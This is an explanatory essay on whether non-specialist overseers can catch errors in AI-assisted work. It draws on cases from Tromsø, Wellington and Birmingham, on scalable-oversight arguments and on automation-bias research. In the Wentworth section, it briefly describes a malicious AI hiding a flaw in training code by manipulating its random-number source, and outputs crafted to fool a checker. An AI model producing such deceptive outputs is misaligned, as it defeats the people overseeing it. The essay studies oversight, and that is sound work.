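# Can non-specialists check AI work they could not have produced?

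## What it means to check work you could not have done

Human oversight of an AI system means that a person watches what the system produces and steps in when the output is wrong or harmful. In many cases that person is a non-specialist overseer, someone who is responsible for accepting or rejecting an output but lacks the expertise to produce it. Examples include a councillor who receives an analysis of school closures, a juror who hears a forensic report, and a paid rater who grades an answer about contract law. Whether such people can find the errors is partly an old question, since courts and councils put lay people in charge of expert work long before AI.

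A recent case comes from Tromsø, a city in northern Norway. In 2021 its council voted in principle for fewer and larger schools and asked the municipality's chief executive for a plan. The plan, published on 18 February 2025, proposed closing eight schools, and a background document set out the research behind the choice. After a public consultation, the plan would go to councillors, who are not elected for their knowledge of education research, to accept or reject. Municipal staff had used ChatGPT to write it, and on 27 March two local newspapers reported that some of the studies in the reference list did not exist. The municipality stopped the consultation and withdrew that version before the council voted on it, and the chief executive and the head of children's services had to step down.

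People outside Tromsø municipality found the false sources in its report after the municipality's own checks had missed them. PwC's *Evaluering av bruk av kunstig intelligens i Tromsø kommune* (2025), which the municipality commissioned, partly blames quality control, because each employee checked their own work and the managers' review was too general to expose the false sources. In *Skolen min*, Giske, Skog and colleagues (2026), journalists at the newspaper iTromsø, describe their own investigation and trace the discovery to teacher education staff at the local university, who looked for the cited articles and could not find them. A separate method report from SKUP (2026), the Norwegian foundation for investigative journalism, credits three school researchers there with extensive work on the story. The journalists then searched library catalogues and the national register of research,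 and phoned the researchers named in the report, who told them that the references and quotations did not exist.

Producing an analysis, finding the errors in someone else's and knowing whom to ask are separate abilities, and a person can have one without the others. Producing this analysis takes knowledge of pupil forecasts, building costs, travel times and the research on schooling. The journalists could ring a professor and ask whether a paper was real without having a view on the education literature. But specialists had already tipped them off, so Tromsø is better evidence that lay people can confirm an error than that they can find one unprompted. The councillors' comments also came late. In coverage reproduced by the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports on AI failures, a Green Party politician made the shrewd remark that the chapter seemed to have been written to support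 a conclusion fixed in advance, but the invented sources were already news by then.

### Four kinds of error

How hard an error is to find depends a good deal on where the evidence of it lies.

Sometimes a careful reader can find a problem using only the work itself, as when a summary contradicts its chapter or two tables give different totals. In November 2025 the consultancy Deloitte told the city council in Wellington, New Zealand, that the council had 330 more staff than it should. A union leader quoted in RNZ's *Deloitte report suggests Wellington City Council has 330 more staff* (2025) pointed to the fine print, where, he said, Deloitte warned that its assumptions needed validating and that nobody should rely on the report for decisions. Anyone who reads both passages can see that a recommendation to cut 330 posts is hard to reconcile with that warning.

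An invented citation takes one more step to catch, because the page looks fine until someone tries to find the source. The Tromsø references were of this kind, and so was a football match that never took place. Before Aston Villa played the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv in Birmingham in November 2025, West Midlands Police gave the city's safety advisory group a written report on the risks. Cooke (2026), in *Inspection of police forces' contributions to safety advisory groups*, a letter from the chief inspector of constabulary to the home secretary, lists the report's errors. One was a 2023 fixture between Maccabi and West Ham, which an interviewee from the force attributed to a search with Microsoft's AI tool Copilot. A fixture list would have exposed the error in a minute. Other errors in the report were harder to catch. Checking the force's claim that 5,000 officers had been deployed when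 Maccabi played in Amsterdam required asking the Dutch police, whose commanders told the inspectors that the number was 1,200 and that they had mentioned 5,000 only in connection with a match in Paris.

Most AI errors on the public record are ones that a lookup can expose. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) lists 100 suspected and confirmed British cases by October 2026, and *Fake citations, nonexistent studies* (Bhattacharya, 2026) collects five episodes in which AI-generated text or citations appeared in official or quasi-official documents. These counts probably reflect how easy it is to prove a citation false once somebody looks. They are a poor guide to how often AI-assisted work goes wrong in other ways.

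A wrong method leaves much less to see. The Wellington figure of 330 turned out to rest on a count that included current employees and vacant roles twice over. According to Wong (2026), in *Mayor*, a council paper of August 2026 added that Deloitte had costed every employee at a full-time salary whatever their hours, which overstated staff spending by $21.5 million, and had assumed that any role with "project" in its title was a duplicate. The same paper put a more accurate figure at 284, before allowing for other doubtful assumptions. No sentence in a report need look odd for its author to have made mistakes like these. Finding them takes the underlying staff data and some idea of how such a count ought to go. (Wellington's mayor says that AI wrote "large chunks" of the report, without saying which. Deloitte says that it uses AI tools where appropriate and that a human must sign off the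 analysis, and it stands by its conclusions. The mistakes may therefore be human ones, but a councillor would have had the same trouble spotting them.)

An analysis can also leave out material it needs. Deloitte had compared councils by staff per thousand households. The union objected that Wellington provides services many other councils do not, such as social housing and work on homelessness, and that 22,000 extra people come into the city to work each day. A comparison like that can mislead even when every number in it is accurate. To notice the gap, readers must already have the missing knowledge, but Tromsø suggests they don't have to be specialists. A parent may know nothing of the research literature and still know a good deal about one school and the road to it. At the public meetings, before anyone had reported a false reference, many parents and staff were already complaining that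 the report had thin analysis and a weak factual basis. Giske and colleagues came to regard the lack of local analysis as perhaps the report's most serious fault.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), an interdisciplinary framework for human oversight, gives a more general account of why a check fails. The overseer must have the relevant cues, notice them, and interpret them correctly. Someone who skims past a contradiction has failed to notice an available cue. With the double-counted staff, a councillor who never received the staffing data lacked the cue, and one who did receive it could still have misread it. More attention helps the skimmer but not the councillor without the data.

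### When a check is worth having

Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as a signal detection task, in which an observer tries to tell a signal from noise and can either miss a signal or mistake noise for one. The hit rate is the share of wrong outputs that the overseer rejects or corrects, and the false alarm rate is the share of correct outputs that the overseer wrongly rejects. Judging an overseer requires both rates, because someone who rejects everything has a perfect hit rate and someone who accepts everything never raises a false alarm. If the two rates are equal, the overseer is doing no better than chance at telling wrong outputs from correct ones.

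To be useful, an overseer has to improve on the deference baseline, which is the accuracy reached by accepting every AI output unchecked.

Suppose an overseer with a hit rate of 30% and a false alarm rate of 10% checks 100 outputs, 10 of which are wrong. The overseer catches three of the errors, misses seven, and rejects nine of the 90 good outputs. That makes 84 correct decisions (81 good outputs accepted and three bad ones rejected), whereas accepting everything would have made 90. The check slightly lowers the error rate among accepted outputs, from 10% to about 8% (seven of 88), but nine of the 12 rejected outputs were good.

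This overseer is three times as likely to reject a bad output as a good one, which is well above chance, but still reduces the number of correct decisions because good outputs are so much more common. Checking increases that number only when e × h is larger than (1 − e) × f, where e is the share of outputs that are wrong, h is the hit rate (the share of wrong outputs rejected) and f is the false alarm rate (the share of good outputs rejected). If one output in ten is wrong, the hit rate has to be more than nine times the false alarm rate.

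Counting wrong decisions treats accepting a bad output and rejecting a good one as equally harmful, but they seldom are. Rejecting a sound plan for school closures means a delay of some months and a second report, while accepting an unsound one may close the wrong school. In the example, the check prevents three bad acceptances but causes nine needless rejections. Leaving aside the overseer's time, it is therefore worthwhile if accepting a wrong output does more than three times as much harm as rejecting a right one. Many public decisions would meet that condition.

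Checking becomes harder to justify as the AI improves. If the AI errs in only 2 of 100 outputs, the same overseer would be expected to catch 0.6 errors and wrongly reject 9.8 good outputs. For checking to be worthwhile, a wrong acceptance must now do more than sixteen times as much harm as a wrong rejection. The overseer is just as accurate as before, but there are fewer errors to catch and at least as many good outputs to reject.

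*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 192 people each answered four two-choice questions, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, a constructed language. Participants answered alone, then questioned an OpenAI model from 2023 for as long as they liked, then answered again. They knew that the model was usually but not always right, and the researchers chose the questions so that its own answer was right on exactly three of each person's four. Participants got 55% right alone and 71% after talking to the model, which is still below the deference baseline of 75%, the score they would have got by always accepting the model's own answer.

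The published figures also allow a rough estimate of the two rates. Each of the 192 participants saw one question that the model had answered wrongly, and 72 of them ended up with the right answer, a hit rate of about 38%. Since overall accuracy was 71%, participants must have abandoned about 18% of the model's correct answers. The 38% overstates how well participants caught errors, because in 20 of the 72 cases the model argued for the correct answer during the conversation, contradicting the answer the researchers had recorded earlier. Recchia and colleagues conclude that anyone proposing an oversight method should test whether it beats simply deferring to the model, but few arrangements outside a laboratory have been tested this way.

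Gaube and colleagues would say that these participants managed some error detection, which means identifying inadequate outputs and deciding whether to override them, but not synergy, where person and machine together do better than either alone. An institution should know which of the two it is getting, though error detection can be enough if the errors are serious enough.

All of this assumes that people agree on which outputs are wrong, and outside an experiment they may not. PwC concluded that the invented references in Tromsø had no effect on the proposal, because the council had already settled on fewer and larger schools in 2021. PwC was working for the municipality, though it also criticised its client freely. If the recommendation stood despite the bad references, a councillor who rejected the report over its sources would have scored a hit if the document was under review, but a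 false alarm if the decision was.

### Jurors, lay magistrates and elected officials

Jurors decide questions of fact. In a criminal trial, they decide whether the prosecution has proved its case; where civil juries exist, they decide who is liable and often for how much. Nearly all the help they get comes in the courtroom. Each side calls witnesses, including experts, and cross-examines the other's. The judge decides which evidence the jury may hear and explains the law, and the jurors then deliberate together. Judges forbid jurors to do their own research, so a juror who suspects that a study does not exist cannot look it up and must rely on the opposing lawyer to have done so.

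A lay magistrate is a volunteer judge in England and Wales who needs no legal qualification. Magistrates usually sit in threes. They decide guilt and sentence in less serious criminal cases, and some also hear family cases. A legal adviser tells them what the law is and how to proceed, but leaves them to judge which witness to believe and whether an expert's method was sound.

Elected officials, who decide policy and spending, have the most freedom of the three. A councillor or minister can postpone a decision, commission a second opinion or phone someone. Permanent staff, consultants and advisory bodies help them, and several people have usually handled a document before it reaches them. Local Government Lawyer's *Councillors should be barred from sitting on Safety Advisory Groups* (2026) explains that in Birmingham the police advised the safety advisory group, which advised the city council,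 which made the decision. Such a chain protects the official only if someone in it checks the information. Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026), a report by members of Parliament, found that the police had failed to do "even basic due diligence" on the information they received, some of which was false material generated by AI. The invented match reached the group only in the report of 24 October, eight days after the group had advised keeping the away fans out. It may still have influenced that advice, since Cooke argues that the report's inaccuracies would already have been in the police commanders' minds when they recommended the ban. The group's chair had also said that the group would rely on the new report to reconsider the question from scratch.

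### Four answers

There are roughly four views on what a non-specialist overseer can achieve. The most hopeful is that checking is easier than producing, so lay people often have the time, skill and money to establish whether an output is right even when they could not have produced it. Sceptics reply that a lay check adds little, because people who cannot judge the substance fall into automation bias, accepting the machine's output instead of seeking and weighing evidence themselves. A third group thinks that lay judges succeed when they have structured help, such as a debate in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers and the judge picks one. A fourth would leave technical correctness to others and ask lay overseers to judge where the claims came from and whose values the decision serves.

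## The case that checking is easier than producing

People judge phones, football matches and builders' work every day without being able to make or do any of it. Jan Leike, then an alignment researcher at OpenAI, based a research strategy on that observation in the 2022 essay *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*. OpenAI wanted AI systems to take over much of the research on making AI safe, while people evaluated the results. The plan relied on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce outputs that human raters approve of, and on AI assistants to help the raters. This approach is a form of scalable oversight, a term for methods meant to let people supervise AI systems that are better than they are at the task. The plan saves labour only if, as Leike puts it, "evaluation is easier than generation".

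Leike thinks checking is easier than producing in a very wide range of cases. Spectators can tell who is winning a match they could never play in, and employers can judge their staff's work in far less time than it takes to do. The most precise figures come from NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference that had separate committees review the same papers. By Leike's estimate, a paper takes more than 1,000 hours to write and about 12 hours to review, yet the committees agreed on 77% of their decisions to accept or reject. But the conference accepts roughly a quarter of submissions, and two committees that each accepted a quarter at random would agree 62.5% of the time, so 77% is less impressive than it sounds. The reviewers were also specialists, and Leike's examples with lay evaluators are often discouraging. Non-experts who award research grants fund a lot of poor work, and buyers of nutritional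 supplements can't tell what is in the pills without a laboratory.

Jason Wei, another AI researcher, describes a spectrum of how hard tasks are to check compared with how hard they are to do in the 2025 essay *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*. A sudoku takes far longer to solve than to check. Adding two 900-digit numbers takes about as long as checking the sum. Fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it, and anyone can invent a diet in a minute that would take years to test. Wei also says any layperson can quickly verify whether a website like Instagram works. Clicking around the site, however, won't show a layperson whether it stores passwords safely.

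Preparation can make work easier to check. With an answer key, anyone can mark a competition maths problem, and a good set of tests lets someone check a program without reading the code. An institution could therefore pay specialists once to write the key or the tests, then have non-specialists apply them many times.

Wei, who is mainly interested in training, proposes a "verifier's law": the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train an AI to do it. Wei therefore expects AI to eventually solve every solvable task that is easy to verify. If so, AI will first get right the outputs that are easiest for lay people to check, and the remaining errors will be concentrated where checking is hard.

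### Hard to find, quick to confirm

The idea has a precise form in computer science. In *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (2024), the mathematician John D. Cook gives the example of multiplying two 1,000-digit prime numbers and asking someone to recover them from the product. Finding the primes is practically impossible, but anyone who is given them can multiply them and compare the result with the original product. The two primes are a certificate, which is material supplied with an answer so that someone can confirm it without redoing the work. A good certificate sharply reduces the time, skill and money needed to establish whether an output is right.

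NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which every "yes" has a certificate that a computer can check quickly. "Quickly" means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve quickly without a certificate. Most computer scientists believe that the two classes differ, which would mean that for some problems finding an answer is much harder than confirming one.

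The definition of NP requires a certificate only for "yes" answers. If someone colours a map with three colours so that no two neighbouring countries match, the coloured map proves that three colours are enough. A failed attempt doesn't prove that three are too few, because another might succeed, and computer scientists know of no comparably short proof that works for maps in general. Similarly, a single passage can show that a report contains a mistake, but not that it contains none.

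An interactive proof lets a weak verifier test a strong prover by asking questions that the prover cannot predict. In a standard illustration, a colour-blind person holds two balls that look identical to them, and a friend claims that one is red and the other green. The colour-blind person puts the balls behind their back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, then shows them again and asks whether they have changed places. The friend can always tell if the colours differ, but can only guess if they are the same. The chance of guessing right 20 times in a row is less than one in a million, so after 20 correct answers the colour-blind person can be almost certain that the colours differ, even though they cannot see the difference.

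Theorists have shown that a verifier with modest computing power can use such questioning to test claims well beyond NP. Blockchain engineers use related methods, and a speaker in Protocolized's *Bridge Atlas Episode 5* describes proofs that even small devices can check. But the colour-blind person succeeds because the claim is exact and a false claim fails half of all rounds. Nobody has a comparable test for "this is the right plan for the city's schools". Debate between two AI systems is an attempt to extend the idea to questions in ordinary language.

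### What the argument needs

For easy checking to help a non-specialist overseer, three things have to be true:

1. The output comes with a certificate.
2. The overseer can read the certificate, or can use a trustworthy program that does.
3. The certificate establishes what the overseer wanted to know.

A mathematical result from 2026 on the Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939, comes close to the ideal. The conjecture concerns polynomial maps, which turn one list of numbers into another by adding and multiplying. A map's Jacobian determinant measures how the map stretches space around each point. Where the determinant isn't zero, the map sends different points to different places if they are close enough together. According to the conjecture, if the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, the map sends different points to different places however far apart they are, and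 a second polynomial map can undo the first.

In July 2026 Levent Alpöge announced a counterexample with three variables and credited the AI system Claude Fable with work that led to it. The mathematician Terence Tao wrote it out in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026). For inputs x, y and z, the three outputs are:

- (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)
- y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
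- 2x − 3x²y − x³z

To refute the conjecture, someone has to show that the map sends two different points to the same place and that its determinant is constant. The first step takes only arithmetic with fractions. The point (0, 0, −1/4) goes to (−1/4, 0, 0), because every term that contains x or y vanishes. The point (1, −3/2, 13/2) goes there too. Both 1 + xy and 4 + 3xy equal −1/2 at that point, so the first output is −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4, the second is −3/2 + 39/8 − 27/8 = 0, and the third is 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0. The second step is to show that the determinant is −2 everywhere, which Cook, in *Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere* (2026), calls a "tedious but simple calculus exercise". Someone who never learned calculus can give it to a computer algebra program.

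Finding the map was harder than checking it. Tao explains that a generic polynomial of this degree has 120 coefficients, while a constant determinant requires about 1,300 equations to hold at once, so brute force would have been very unlikely to succeed. Tao's text of 21 July gives the number as 1,299, although the formula beside it comes to 1,329. The slip doesn't matter here, because anyone can test the three formulas without trusting the commentary, whereas a similar slip in a policy brief might reasonably make a reader doubt the rest.

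An overseer who has confirmed both facts must still rely on mathematicians to know that they contradict the conjecture. The same difficulty arises with proof assistants such as Lean and Isabelle, programs that check every step of a proof written in a formal language. Lean versions of the counterexample appeared on the day of the announcement, and *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) presents an independent version in Isabelle. AI helped write the Isabelle version, which is harmless because Isabelle checks the finished proof whoever wrote it.

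Isabelle can't determine whether the formal statement means what mathematicians mean by the conjecture. If someone typed "constant" instead of "non-zero constant", for example, a proof assistant would accept the map that sends every point to zero as a counterexample, because its determinant is zero everywhere and it is not invertible. That would not disprove the actual conjecture. Ramos and colleagues reduce this risk by proving that their formal Jacobian consists of the ordinary partial derivatives from calculus, and they state that they claim nothing about the two-variable case. Comparing definitions in this way is usually much less work than checking a long proof, but it requires someone who knows the subject.

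### A policy brief with 20 citations

Most of what reaches a councillor comes with much weaker certificates. Suppose an AI system writes a policy brief with 20 citations, and a councillor with no background in the subject has to accept or reject it. The times below are illustrative.

Checking that a source exists takes 2 minutes, so checking all 20 takes 40 minutes. Each citation works as a small certificate, since it identifies the source to look for, and the councillor can trust a library catalogue as the program that checks it. But knowing that the sources exist settles very little of what the councillor wanted to know.

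If a councillor takes 30 minutes to check that a source supports the sentence citing it, checking a brief with 20 sources takes ten hours. A page number and a quotation for each source would shorten the job. Some sources will take longer than half an hour, because a study may report an effect that a trained reader would distrust immediately, and the councillor may not see why.

For someone who doesn't know the field, searching for what the brief left out has no clear end. The claim that no important study is missing covers everything written on the subject, and nothing in the brief can prove it. A specialist might notice the omission in a minute. Once the specialist names the missing study, the councillor can confirm in about half an hour that it exists and contradicts the brief.

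Sampling saves time, provided that whoever produced the brief can't predict which citations the councillor will pick. If four of the 20 are invented, a random five will include at least one of them about 72% of the time. If only one is invented, the chance is 25%. The colour-blind person can bring the risk of being fooled close to zero with a few more questions, but the councillor can't do the same with a few more checks, because the other 19 citations can all be correct when one is invented.

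How much of this is worth doing depends on the stakes. Once the overseer's time counts, a check pays for itself when

e × h × A > (1 − e) × f × R + c

where e, h and f are the error share, hit rate and false alarm rate as before, A is the harm from accepting a wrong output, R the harm from rejecting a right one, and c the verification cost. Say that one brief in ten cites an invented source, and that looking up every citation always exposes it and never raises a false alarm. The 40 minutes are then well spent if accepting such a brief does more harm than losing 400 minutes of the councillor's time. Say also that one brief in ten misuses a source and that ten hours of reading catches half of these, again without false alarms. Now the harm has to exceed 200 hours of the councillor's time. The closure of a school probably clears both thresholds, while a routine briefing note may clear only the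 lower one.

Choosing which checks to buy is a separate skill. *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (2026) describes an experiment in which AI models decided whether to pay for a test of a collaborator before relying on it. In 32 of the 74 scenarios, the test cost more than its information was worth. Six models kept buying the test in these scenarios. Gemini bought it in 26 of them and Sonnet in 29. Models also skipped tests that would have been worth the cost. Human overseers may err more often toward checking too little, because they get bored.

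A councillor might give the ten hours of reading to another AI system, but then that system has to be a trustworthy reader. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) asked AI models to look for security flaws in code and gave them notes from an analysis tool, some of which the researchers had falsified. False assurances that a safeguard was present lowered the detection of real flaws by up to 19 percentage points. False warnings that a safeguard was missing never significantly lowered accuracy, and the models often looked for the safeguard and found it. When Liu and Gao had one model verify each note separately and then showed it which notes had failed, its accuracy under false assurances rose by 12 points. A second model's gain was smaller and not statistically significant. If checking policy briefs is like checking code, an AI reader's report that a source supports a claim needs more scrutiny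 than a report that it doesn't.

### Whether people use a cheap check

Easy checking helps only if people do it. In many early experiments on AI advice, people accepted the AI's mistakes at least as often when it explained its answers as when it didn't, which suggested that they weren't checking. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, suspected that checking the explanations in those experiments had been too much work. Someone who can solve a problem alone, check the AI's explanation or accept the AI's answer unchecked will weigh the effort of each against the reward for being right. If reading the explanation takes as much effort as solving the problem, accepting the answer unchecked is tempting.

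In five studies, 731 participants solved mazes with help from a simulated AI. In easy mazes, people accepted the AI's wrong answers just as often with an explanation as without one. In harder mazes, explanations reduced this over-reliance, because following a route that is already drawn is much less work than finding one. Over-reliance also fell when the explanation was easier to use and when the researchers paid more for correct answers. In the last study, participants put a higher money value on explanations that were easy to understand and on explanations for hard mazes.

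These results show that people respond to how much effort checking takes, which counts against the view that deference to machines is simply human nature. But mazes are a very favourable case for checking, because anyone can check a highlighted route, and the route proves exactly what the participant wants to know.

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation helps someone decide only to the extent that it lets them verify the AI's answer. Fok and Weld compiled 29 experimental results. In five, the person and the AI together did better than either alone, and in all five the explanation allowed verification, as with a highlighted route or a passage that contained the answer to a trivia question. In 21, the explanation did not allow verification, and the pair did no better than the better partner. These explanations typically showed which features had most influenced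 the AI, such as a defendant's age in a prediction of reoffending, but not whether its answer was right. The other three results were ambiguous, because showing only the AI's answer and its confidence worked as well as adding the explanation. Fok and Weld sorted the published experiments into verifiable and unverifiable themselves, however, so knowing the outcomes may have influenced the sorting.

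Later experiments mostly fit the claim. Zhang, Buchner and colleagues found in *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer* (2024) that showing people the features behind a prediction reduced over-reliance on easy decisions but not on hard ones. This looks like the reverse of the maze result. A likely reason is that a harder maze takes longer to solve but its highlighted route is still easy to follow, while judging a list of features takes the same knowledge as making the decision.

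The review *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) highlights a large preregistered experiment from *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, which separated the effects of three parts of a chatbot's answer. Explanations alone made people rely more on the answer, whether or not it was correct. People over-relied less when the answer cited sources or when a wrong explanation contradicted itself. The review also describes a study in which three interventions reduced over-reliance in some settings but generally did not help people judge better when to rely on the AI.

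The question is still open. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) calls the findings on explanations and reliance conflicting. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) argues that the field has lacked a formal measure of whether an AI's justifications help people tell right answers from wrong ones. It also cites prover-verifier games, which train models to write reasoning that people can follow and check. Such training could make certificates more common, but the paper also mentions a 2026 finding that how easily people can verify a model's written reasoning does not correlate with its accuracy.

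### Wentworth's objection and the replies

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, thinks the intuition that checking is easier than producing comes from a biased sample. NP is by definition the class of problems whose solutions are easy to verify. In *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, he says the lesson people draw from NP therefore amounts to "verification is easier among problems for which verification is easy". His counterexample is programs that halt, meaning they eventually stop running. Anyone can write one in a single line, but no general procedure can determine, for every program, whether it halts.

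Several people replied under the essay that a checker doesn't have to accept every program. One compared the task to ordering a pile of sand more than six inches tall. If the delivered pile is 6.000001 inches, the customer can ask for more sand instead of buying a better ruler. An overseer can likewise send back a program or policy brief that is too hard to check. Leike also argues that people should throw out answers that an AI "intuits" but can't give evidence for, even though some will be right. This rule is sensible, but an overseer who rejects everything uncertified will also reject a large share of the good work.

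The rule also depends on overseers noticing that they haven't understood. Wentworth points out that an adversary would look for outputs that fool the checker, who would then see no reason to send them back. Leike accepts that deliberately deceptive outputs may be much harder to evaluate. In his example, a malicious AI could hide a flaw in training code by manipulating the source of its random numbers, and an evaluator who had never heard of the trick would miss it.

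Wentworth and a commenter also disagreed about how much a checker has to catch. Wentworth argued that reviewing a paper is easier than writing one only because nobody expects reviewers to find every problem. The commenter answered that authors don't avoid every error either, and that safe delegation requires only a meaningful chance of catching a bad result. That may be true when an employee will do hundreds of similar tasks and fears being caught, but it is less reassuring when a council has to make one decision that it can't easily reverse.

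The most useful reply for lay oversight is that confirming an error is much easier than finding it. A security hole may take an expert weeks to discover, but once the expert points it out, others can usually see it. The commenter looked at entries from a contest in which programmers hide malicious behaviour in innocent-looking code, and judged that laypeople could recognise the tricks fairly quickly once shown where to look. Much the same happened in Tromsø. Wentworth doubts that this always works, and cites the unreliability of juries as a sign that ordinary people can't always follow a correct objection. Another commenter replied that juries may go wrong for other reasons. However many errors people point out and fix, the overseer can't know that none are left.

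Wentworth's *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024) contrasts this pessimism with the views of Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher with more faith in delegation. Using refrigerators as an example, Wentworth claims that most household goods are worse than they need to be in ways that buyers never notice. Buyers don't know what to pay attention to, so manufacturers have little reason to improve the goods. One reply was that a buyer with limited time needs only a refrigerator that improves their life, not the best possible one, and that inspection often shows popular products to be more cleverly designed than they look.

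Much of this argument is about whether checking takes less effort than producing. A non-specialist overseer also needs to be able to do the checking. Reviewing an engineer's calculations for a bridge may take a tenth of the effort of making them and still be beyond every member of the council.

Leike's more recent optimism depends on the checker being an expert. In *Alignment is not solved* (January 2026), Leike expects researchers to be able to follow the work of an AI about as good as they are at alignment research, since "it's our domain of expertise after all". Leike also reports little progress on "hard fuzzy tasks" and warns that many current methods will fail in the same way once models act in ways that researchers no longer understand. Councillors and jurors are often already in that position when they receive expert work.

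## The case that a lay check adds little

The view that a lay check adds little rests on two worries. The first is that people who work with a machine may stop checking it, even when a check would be easy. The second is that people with much less knowledge than the machine may have nothing to contribute, however hard they try. Psychologists have studied the first since the 1990s, mostly in pilots, students and clinicians who knew how to check. The argument for the second needs only some arithmetic, and this worry is more serious for a councillor or a juror.

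### A monitor that sometimes failed

By the 1990s flight computers were plotting routes and diagnosing faults as well as helping to fly the plane. The psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka studied what happens when such a computer is wrong. Their paper with colleagues, *Automation bias* (1998), traces two kinds of mistake to automation bias: commission errors, in which a person follows the machine's wrong advice, and omission errors, in which a person misses a problem because the machine did not flag it.

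The team had pilots of computerised aircraft fly scenarios with opportunities for both omission and commission errors. *Automation Bias and Prescribing Decision Support* (2012), Goddard's doctoral thesis reviewing this research, gives an omission rate of 55% for a 1997 paper by the team. The reviews conflict on commission errors. Goddard gives a rate of 0% for the 1997 paper, while a 2010 review by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey gives 100% for the 1998 paper, so neither figure is strong evidence.

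Skitka's *Automation*, a report to NASA from the late 1990s, offers a cleaner comparison. In its experiment, 80 undergraduates flew eight simulated sessions of just over eight minutes each on a computer. They followed a moving target with a joystick and pressed a button whenever a gauge went into the red or the plane passed a marker on a map. Half of them also had an automated aid that announced these events and recommended a response. The aid missed six of the 100 events and gave the wrong instruction for six others. Skitka had told the students that the aid could fail but that the gauges and map were always right, so a glance at them would have exposed every error.

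Students without the aid missed an average of 0.18 of the six unannounced events, and students with it missed 2.44. The aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, and only one of them followed none.

Students who had the aid still did better than those who didn't, getting 88.7 of the 100 events right compared with 83.7. But the aid itself was right on 88, so a student who always followed it would have scored almost the same. The aided students avoided about 5.6 of its 12 errors (47%), but they got about five of the 88 events wrong where the aid was right. Their overall gain over always following the aid was less than one event in a hundred.

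Skitka then ran three studies that described scenarios in an aeroplane, a car and a nuclear power plant. Participants learned what the computer recommended, what the gauges indicated and how reliable each was. Given this information, they showed no general preference for the computer. Skitka concludes that the students in the simulator had mostly failed to look at the gauges, rather than looking at them and dismissing them.

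### Why people stop looking

Following advice takes less work than checking it, and the maze experiments showed that people respond strongly to that difference. Lyell and Coiera (2017), in *Automation bias and verification complexity*, reviewed earlier studies and found automation bias in tasks where the advice was complicated to verify, typically diagnosis. *Check the box!*, a 2023 experiment on AI tools that shortlist job applicants, found that how thoroughly people checked affected how well they decided. Saving effort can't fully explain Skitka's results, though, because looking at a gauge takes almost no effort.

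People also defer because they think the machine knows more. Goddard describes reliance as a trade-off between trust in the machine and self-confidence, and cites a study in which physicians deferred more often when they were unsure of their own diagnosis. A non-specialist overseer usually has good reason to be unsure. Skitka's students only partly fit this explanation. They underrated the aid, guessing that it caught about 81% of events when it caught 94%, yet many obeyed it. Still, students who thought it gave more wrong instructions made fewer errors of both kinds.

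Parasuraman and Manzey's account centres on attention. People with several tasks shift their attention away from whatever the machine seems to be handling, which is reasonable until the machine fails. Skitka's students, for example, had a continuous joystick task. People can also look at the right information without attending to it. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (2017) describes experiments in which participants opened the information that showed the advice was wrong and still followed the advice. Lyell and Coiera found automation bias even in people who had only one task, so it doesn't require a heavy workload.

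Vigilance falls when errors are rare. According to *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, highly accurate automation makes automation bias more common, so clinicians are less able to catch the failures that remain. Earlier research cited in *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) found more such errors with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. A councillor who reads one AI-assisted report a month gets very little practice at catching errors. If one in ten reports is wrong, the councillor will see about one bad report a year. At an error rate of 2%, it will be about one every four years, and the councillor may never find out which one it was.

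People can also feel less responsible when an aid helps them. Skitka's students answered a questionnaire afterwards, and those who felt that the aid had relieved them of responsibility had made more errors. (The correlation was 0.44 for omission errors and 0.66 for commission errors, although people who have just made mistakes may want to share the blame.) In another experiment, Skitka had 144 students fly alone or in pairs, and the pairs made as many errors as the individuals, perhaps because each partner relied on the other. Adding the word "Verify" to every instruction changed nothing, and telling students that they must verify had no significant effect. Teaching them about the two kinds of error helped a little. Students taught this way obeyed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 under ordinary training, but overlooked as many unannounced events as those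 with ordinary training.

Most of this research predates AI systems that write fluent prose. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, says it is plausible that confident language worsens the bias, but none of the studies it identified had tested this directly. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* (2026) cites a randomised trial in which doctors who used a language model showed automation bias in their diagnoses. Such a trial shows that doctors follow wrong advice from a language model, but to show that they follow it because it is well written, researchers would have to give other doctors the same advice in clumsy prose. The evidence on explanations is somewhat better. In the experiment described earlier, explanations made people rely more on a chatbot's answer whether or not it was right.

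### How often wrong advice does damage

Goddard pooled four experiments in which medical staff worked with or without a computer aid that was wrong. They made the wrong decision in 54% of cases with the faulty aid and 42% without it. After weighting the studies, Goddard estimates that the aid raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26%. Most of the people who agreed with a wrong computer would therefore have been wrong without it. The single figure also combines studies that differ from each other, since one compared nurses checking computer-generated drug orders with nurses checking handwritten ones.

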